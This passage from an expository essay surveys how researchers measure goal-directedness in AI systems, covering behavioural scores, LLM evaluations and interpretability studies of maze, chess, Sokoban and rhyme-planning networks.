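| What the mouse does | Average log-probability of the best fit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | −0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |

The first score is ln 2, the highest possible for one choice between two options. The maximum rises with the number of choices, because a longer run can provide more evidence that the mouse isn't moving at random. The mouse in the last row gets a positive score because a mouse that never gets the cheese in a hundred tries is unlikely to be avoiding it by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead. The score rightly stays the same if someone doubles every utility or adds a constant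 to all of them, since those changes don't affect which actions are better.

Unlike the adaptation test, this measure applies directly to a finished network, without retraining. But it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations tested, not whether the behaviour occurs because of the goal. Suppose a mouse always goes right. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse scores 0.69 for both the cheese and the right-hand side. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the same mouse scores 0 for the cheese and still scores 0.69 for the right-hand side. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

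The measure is also worse at separating ends from means. If a mouse's moves affect the cheese only through the square it ends up on, the mouse must score at least as high for the best-fitting goal about squares as for the best-fitting goal about cheese. MacDermott and colleagues present this as useful because one can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. An agent that is directed at something next week must also appear directed at something tomorrow. But because the measure can't rank the cheese above the square, it only partly explains what the mouse is after.

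One of their experiments also shows that a high score for some goal does not prove that a system was built, or has learned, to pursue it. In a small grid with a cliff, they tested a policy that moved at random about one time in ten and otherwise made the best move for the grid's own rewards. It scored 2.4 for those rewards, but when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, they found one that scored about 26. This is probably because the measure models an agent as making fewer mistakes where they would lose more reward, whereas this policy was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else.

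### Objections from Rajcic and Søgaard

Rajcic and Søgaard direct much of their criticism of behavioural measures at this one. From their example of a grid with no cheese, they conclude that under this definition every agent is goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score in such cases is 0. If nothing the mouse does affects the utility, every policy achieves the same average utility, and the most random policy with that average is the uniform one, which predicts the mouse's actions no better than a random guess.

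In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so it means only that every behaviour is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That objection would be fair if the score were a ranking, but MacDermott and colleagues treat it as an amount of evidence, so 0 means there is no evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese. The example raises a more serious problem, because even a mouse that is plainly searching for the missing cheese scores 0 until someone tests it in a grid that has some.

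Two of their other examples have similar answers. A stone that craves cheese can't move, so it has only one option and its maximum score is ln 1, which is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof may cover this case. They are less sure about a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, because the answer depends on how one sets up the problem. If the utility depends only on ending up in the hole, every policy again does equally well and the score is 0. If it depends on how soon the mouse gets there, the score may be higher, but the goal is then different.

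The measure in the 2024 paper only partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely goals are specified. They ask, for example, how one could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. The measure can sometimes distinguish such goals. In the cliff grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. With four squares, that policy scored 18.9 for the target they had set and about 35 for the best-fitting goal. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better. But someone has to choose which variables a goal may mention, and MacDermott and colleagues say that the score depends heavily on this choice. At one extreme, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for some goal that concerns only its own actions.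 They conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful.

The measure is also defined for a single agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that move at the same time, each able to smell the cheese and observe the other's choice. Each choice is then a cause of the other, so the arrows form a loop, which the 2024 definition doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways to handle such loops, but they point out that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

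Part of this difficulty comes from the example, since two simultaneous choices can't respond to each other. If each mouse sees only the other's earlier moves, the loop disappears, and one can measure either mouse by treating the other as part of its surroundings. A harder problem arises when each mouse's *policy* depends on the other's, as when one bluffs and the other learns to expect it. Kenton and colleagues can represent this case because they allow loops between mechanism variables. But their procedure can fail when agents share a goal, as the mice would if they shared the cheese. When they tried it on a person and a robot with the same goal, it attributed all the decisions to one agent.

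These problems are part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case against objective measures of goal-directedness. They argue that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. They add that anyone who starts from Dennett's view, on which several interpretations can be equally good if each predicts well, has already given up on objectivity. The score does depend on the choice of variables, just as the speed of a train depends on a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame must agree on the speed. Likewise, once we have chosen the variables, the situations and the possible utility functions, it isn't up to us whether the mouse scores 0.19 or 0.69. Their argument does rule out a single number for how goal-directed a system is that doesn't specify the goal, the alternatives and the situations.

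### Separating goals from ability

A low score can mean that a system isn't pursuing a goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

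Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16.5, and they would average 17 if the model made full use of its measuring skill. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model with poor measuring skill can score 1 without finding the best pair, so the formula allows for an agent that does its best and fails. However, the score is undefined for Rajcic and Søgaard's stone, because the stone's best result is also its random result, which gives 0/0.

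Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from smaller tasks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a model could improve its estimate by measuring a block several times. In one task, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers recorded its errors, added errors of that size to the true heights in a simulation, and calculated how tall the towers would be if the model always chose the two blocks that seemed highest. They also asked models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build the towers while 20% of their actions went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. A final task combined measuring, planning and building.

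They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

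The scores differed from plain success at the tasks, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered them, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could have done. All eight models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

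The word "goal-directedness" may suggest more than the formula measures. A model that stops measuring early may be only weakly directed at building the tower, or it may be pursuing another goal as well. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which they compare to an animal's need to save energy. If so, a model that scores 0.75 could be fully directed at a mixture of goals, of which building the tower is only one. The method also assumes that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model had not used its full ability in the small task either, the researchers would have underestimated that ability, and the model's score would have been too high.

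*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes up the same problem of ability. It describes an agent that first took standard capability tests and then faced controlled changes to its surroundings. Task difficulty and irrelevant cues that resembled goals both affected the agent's behaviour, while changes that left the difficulty the same did not. The agent also coped with tasks in which it had to reach one goal as a means to another. Limited ability could explain the effect of difficulty, but it is harder to explain the effect of the irrelevant cues in that way. Their effect suggests that the agent was responding partly to things that looked like goals, as well as to its own goal.

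These behavioural tests cannot distinguish a program that keeps track of the cheese from one that looks up stored moves if both make the same moves in every test. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes also using interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable. For a trained network, that means changing the numbers inside it.

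## Goal representations and planning found inside trained networks, from 2023

The pointer machine moves toward 20 because it stores the number 20 before it moves. If a trained network also has an internal state that stands for an outcome, and this state causes its behaviour, then explaining its goal-directed behaviour requires no unusual kind of cause. Like the desire of Spinoza's builder, the state exists before the behaviour, whether or not the outcome ever comes about.

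Researchers can test this hypothesis because they can record and change any number that a network computes. They would have support for it if they could read the outcome from the network's internal state before the behaviour occurs, redirect the behaviour toward a different outcome by changing that state, and do both in situations unlike those in training. Reading the outcome is weak evidence on its own because a state can predict a move without affecting it, just as a program could print "LEFT" before each left turn without the message causing the turn.

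A network could pass all three tests while representing only its next few steps and not the outcome they lead to. If it fails them, it might represent neither and have only many local habits that together look goal-directed. The essay *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal, and points out that a maze solver could use either a systematic search or a good set of rules of thumb. A reader replied that two such solvers would behave differently in some maze, even if they matched in every maze used for training and testing. If so, tests in unfamiliar mazes give the most useful behavioural evidence of which kind a solver is.

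### Moving the target in the maze network

The eleven grids that track the cheese in the maze network each hold 16 by 16 numbers. These numbers are activations, so unlike the weights, they change with the input. Mini and colleagues found that the high values follow the cheese even when it is far from the region where it was always placed in training.

To test whether the grids affect the mouse's moves, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven grids with those from another. They then checked the network's preferred move at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. The replacement changed that move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore affect the moves mostly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some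 other information.

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation out of 32,768 to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to every square in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability of each move along the direct route was 0.647, or 0.695 when they changed all eleven grids, compared with 0.2 for a mouse choosing at random among its five actions. Control was still far from complete, since a mouse with a 0.647 probability of making each correct move would follow a ten-move route only about 1.3% of the time. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

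These runs are an experimental version of the puzzle of the missing outcome. The maze contained no cheese, and the mouse moved toward a square because of a number that was in place before it moved. The runs also help answer whether the grids represent the position of the cheese or merely vary with it. The false value affected the mouse much as real cheese does, and the mouse sometimes ignored it, as it sometimes ignores real cheese. It is therefore reasonable to call this a mistake about where the cheese is.

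The eleven grids represent where the cheese is, but that isn't enough to represent a goal, since another network could have the same grids and steer the mouse away from the cheese. The cheese is a target because of what the later layers do with the grids, and nobody has fully described that process. In the pointer machine, the grids would correspond to the setting *g* and the later layers to *k*(*g* − *x*), though the layers are less reliable.

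Mini and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the cheese attracted the mouse. They subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made moves toward the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect. They found that subtracting it often made the network act as if the cheese weren't there, so this too seems to have changed where the cheese appeared to be, not how much it mattered. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. The network is best described as representing a target location and having a separate tendency to head for the top right.

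### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the researchers switched the search off and examined only the network that proposes moves. This network has 109 million parameters and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

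The experiments used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network could learn to make such knight moves from how the position looks, without representing the rook's later move.

To check, the researchers altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the run on the original. Copying the activations for the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most sensitive of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

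Jenner and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts something from a network's activations. The probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. They traced part of the effect to one number that controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The information moves "backward in time", as they describe it, only in the order of the game, since the network completes all of these steps before it proposes the knight move.

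The network also uses some of the consequences of the later move. Some of its connections follow the way pieces move, so that a rook's square affects the squares the rook could reach. Cutting such connections out of the third move's landing square reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that it processes several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depended heavily on the position.

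This is good evidence that the network represents future steps. It is weaker evidence that the network represents a goal, because the probe identifies a move to h4, not checkmate or victory. It also doesn't show that the represented moves determine what the network plays.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that a network sometimes fails to choose the winning move even when it contains signs of look-ahead. They identified the move each layer favours by skipping the later layers and applying the network's final output stage. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. In these puzzles, a probe could still identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

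Most of the winning moves in these puzzles were sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers shift the network towards safer moves. They changed the activations in a late layer to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

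### Routes for boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned to play Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The method was model-free, meaning that nobody gave the network a model for predicting the effects of its moves. The network has a memory and goes through three rounds of computation before each move.

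Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a fifth possible answer to each. A probe computes a weighted sum of the square's 32 activations for each answer, using different weights each time, and picks the answer with the highest sum. The probes did far better than similar ones that had only the picture of the board. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

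To change a plan, the researchers added a probe's weights for the desired answer to the activations. For example, if there are only two activations, 3 and −1, and the probe's weights for "never" are 1 and 2, the score for "never" is 3 − 2 = 1. Adding the weights changes the activations to 4 and 1, and the score becomes 4 + 2 = 6. This method always raises the probe's score, here by 1² + 2² = 5. The experiment is informative only because the network's behaviour also changed, which the higher score did not guarantee.

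Researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activations to encode "never" on the short route and directions toward the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
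|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait for five steps before moving, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation. In levels unlike those in training, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through, the researchers still found plans that adapted to the change. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans was less systematic, consisting of examples in which it replaced a route that wouldn't work with a longer one that would.

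Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly explained how this can happen. In their own Sokoban network, certain activations store future moves, and certain weights extend a route from one square to the next. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it. Each rule covers only a small part of the board, but together they find a way across it, so a network made of local rules can't be assumed to lack a plan.

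The Sokoban experiments give the best evidence of a represented plan, since the network represents a whole route and follows it even after an experimenter has changed it. But the interventions changed only the route by which the player or the box reached its destination. They did not give the network a different aim, such as pushing boxes into corners, or identify an internal state that would do so. The locations of the targets come from the input image, as the location of the cheese does in the maze experiments, and the network's tendency to extend routes back from the targets is encoded in its weights.

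### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a useful test of planning in a language model because the rhyme comes at the end of a line but constrains the words before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Activations associated with "rabbit" were present before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in a different word. When they added activations for an unrelated word, the model could write a line that led sensibly to that word.

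*What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into two parts. In forward planning, an early internal state that represents a later word helps cause the model to write that word. In backward planning, the represented word influences the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" must first write "an" rather than "a". The study tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that changing their activations altered both parts.

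Backward planning matters more for goals because the outcome governs the steps that lead to it. The evidence is mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing the rhyme activations in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made them use the new rhyme. The researchers then gave the models the words written after this change, but without changing the activations again. If those words had prepared for the new rhyme, the models should often have completed the line with it. Instead they returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets where the models had already rhymed successfully.

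*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of a state that researchers can read but the model doesn't use. In Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, and did so better in larger models. But replacing those activations had a noticeable effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to rely on the word that the second line had to rhyme with. In Gemma-3-27B, the state that controlled the rhyme moved from that word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads, which pass information between words, accounted for about 90% of this effect.

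Interventions worked in all 23 models in one study but in almost none of the models in another. The studies used different methods, and one possible reason for the difference is that a strong artificial change to a state can influence a model that doesn't normally depend on that state. Ma and Rui's evidence suggests that most of these models can rhyme without representing a future word. They can look back at "grab it" when they reach the rhyme, which is closer to a local habit than to planning. Gemma-3-27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to represent a word before writing it, and in Haiku the word also shapes the line that leads to it.

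### What a probe can find

All of these probes depend on categories that researchers chose beforehand, which is a bigger problem when the category is "goal-directed". In 2024, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of models trained with sparse feedback, given in only a few situations, from those of models trained with dense feedback. They took sparse feedback to correspond to goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such methods start from examples of goal-directed systems and rely on the classifier to generalise, without exact criteria for judging whether it has. The classifier may have learned only to recognise sparse feedback, which could also produce a network that has merely memorised a route.

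Rajcic and Søgaard add that different networks can have the same goal in very different forms. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and asked a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights alone. It did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, but the experiment doesn't show this, because looking at weights separately can reveal little about what they do together. For example, multiplying an input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying it by 1 and then by 6. Running each network on examples of both tasks would probably distinguish the two groups.

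Their other objection is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse might look for cheese while its internal states register only something yellow. This is a good reason not to label a state "cheese" too quickly. But if a yellow ball would attract the mouse equally well, it seems better to say that the mouse is looking for yellow things, which have usually been cheese.

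Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, had made a related point about simulated creatures that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Perfect players emerged in 13 of 50 populations, with control networks of at most eight simple elements. Larger creatures in a similar game stored only about 0.6 bits of information about the blocks beyond their current sensor input, less than the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. This is a fairly clear case of goal-directed behaviour that needs little or no representation of the goal.

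Albantakis warns that a decoder may find information that the system doesn't use. She also argues that goals can be meaningful *for* a system only if its parts influence one another in loops, so that they form an integrated whole. Two of her creatures play their game perfectly, but only one has such a loop. That difference may affect whether anything matters to a creature, but it doesn't help explain why either one moved under a particular block. Researchers can find that out by changing what the creature's sensors or its few internal elements register.

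### Several goals in one network

Even if researchers find a state that represents a target, the network may contain other states that represent conflicting targets. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that a system must have somewhat coherent goals to be an agent. Dennett's intentional stance includes this requirement, since one can't predict much from unrelated aims. Accounts that treat goals as real internal representations usually omit it. Shea holds that an AI system becomes more of an agent as its mechanisms for unifying its goals become more sophisticated.

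The maze network does badly by this standard. Mini and colleagues could strengthen the pull of the corner and weaken the pull of the cheese at the same time, and each change had its own effect. In chess, looking ahead and playing safe usually both help to win. When they conflict, the chess network may play the safe move, even though its own estimate of the chance of winning favoured the sacrifice in 97.0% of the puzzles where it dropped the solution. Given enough time, the full engine's search combines the proposed moves with the estimates and recovers the winning move, and so unifies them in the way Shea has in mind.

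Unified goals seem a sensible requirement for calling a whole system an agent, but too strong a requirement for explaining a single action. A woman who wants both to save money and to travel may have no settled way of reconciling the two, but she can still walk to work to save the bus fare. Similarly, the mouse can turn left because of the cheese in one maze and head for the corner in the next.

### The form and the meaning of a goal

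In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) extend the linguistic distinction between form and meaning to goals. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but mean the same thing. They suggest that a goal's form is the way a system represents it, such as a reward for each situation, and that its meaning is the preference among policies that it expresses. Eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal in meaning, but the second is an easier starting point for planning.

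Two reward functions can look different but express the same preferences. Suppose a mouse gets 10 points for reaching the cheese, and a programmer adds a point for each step closer and subtracts one for each step away. If later points count as much as earlier ones, every route from the start to the cheese gains the same extra total, so the preferences among those routes don't change. Without the penalty, the mouse could collect points forever by stepping back and forth.

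Such a reward can't express some preferences. For example, a mouse might pass through two junctions, reaching the second whichever way it turns at the first, with the goal of turning the same way at both. Turning left earns *a* at the first junction and *c* at the second, and turning right earns *b* and *d*. The two acceptable policies earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. A reward could express this goal only if it depended on what the mouse did earlier. Abel and Ho report a general theorem of this kind from 2021.

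Because of this distinction, finding a state isn't enough to identify a goal. The number +5.5 has no meaning by itself, and we learn what it contributes to by seeing which routes it makes the mouse prefer. Abel and Ho also think that goals typically combine with knowledge about the world. The edited activation does this to some extent. The same change can lead to a left turn in one maze and an upward move in another, depending on the walls, whereas a habit of turning left would not adapt to them.

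They also warn that averaging the behaviour suited to each of two goals may not achieve both. Suppose a rat has one best route for collecting a large cheese and a small blue one, and another for the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes may send it straight to the large cheese and past both small ones, so it needs a new route for the combined goal. Even if researchers can add two states together inside a network, they still have to check that the result sensibly pursues both goals and isn't a compromise that achieves neither.

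### Whether the mechanism replaces the goal

The mechanism behind a behaviour can make it wrong to explain that behaviour by a goal, as in Bennett's example of the chameleon's tongue. If a language model chooses its rhyme by using the previous line, it is misleading to say that it wrote the middle of the current line in order to reach "rabbit".

The Sokoban mechanism supports the goal statement "The player went round the box to push it onto the target". This is a good explanation partly because the network contains a route to the target that helps cause the moves. Kim's exclusion argument doesn't force a choice between the goal explanation and the mechanistic one if both refer to the same activations. The goal statement also applies to other boards and to networks that store their routes differently, just as the explanation of Putnam's peg by its shape applies to other cases. In the maze,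 the mechanism both supports and corrects the goal statement, because the cheese is only one of the things that attract the mouse.

Finding a representation in a network does not explain why the network has it. The maze network has its cheese grids because of training, which is what Dretske calls a structuring cause. When an experimenter writes +5.5 into a grid, the value comes from the experimenter, but it influences the mouse only because of connections that training produced.

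Bush and colleagues give some evidence about how plans form in their network. They saved a copy of it every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately they could read a plan from a copy, the more additional levels that copy tended to solve when it first waited five steps. One would expect this if training strengthened the plans because they helped to solve levels, although a correlation can't prove it. As with CoinRun, the training history alone isn't enough to establish what the goal is.

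The chess network learned both to look ahead and to prefer safe moves, and these tendencies conflict in some puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues calculated that in the puzzles where the network dropped the winning move, the training target would have given that move 93.1% of the weight on average. The positions had most likely never occurred in training, and the researchers suggest that the preference for safe moves came from positions where it was sensible. If so, the network has both tendencies because they tended to lead to good results, and only its present mechanism explains why the preference for safe moves overrode the look-ahead in these puzzles.
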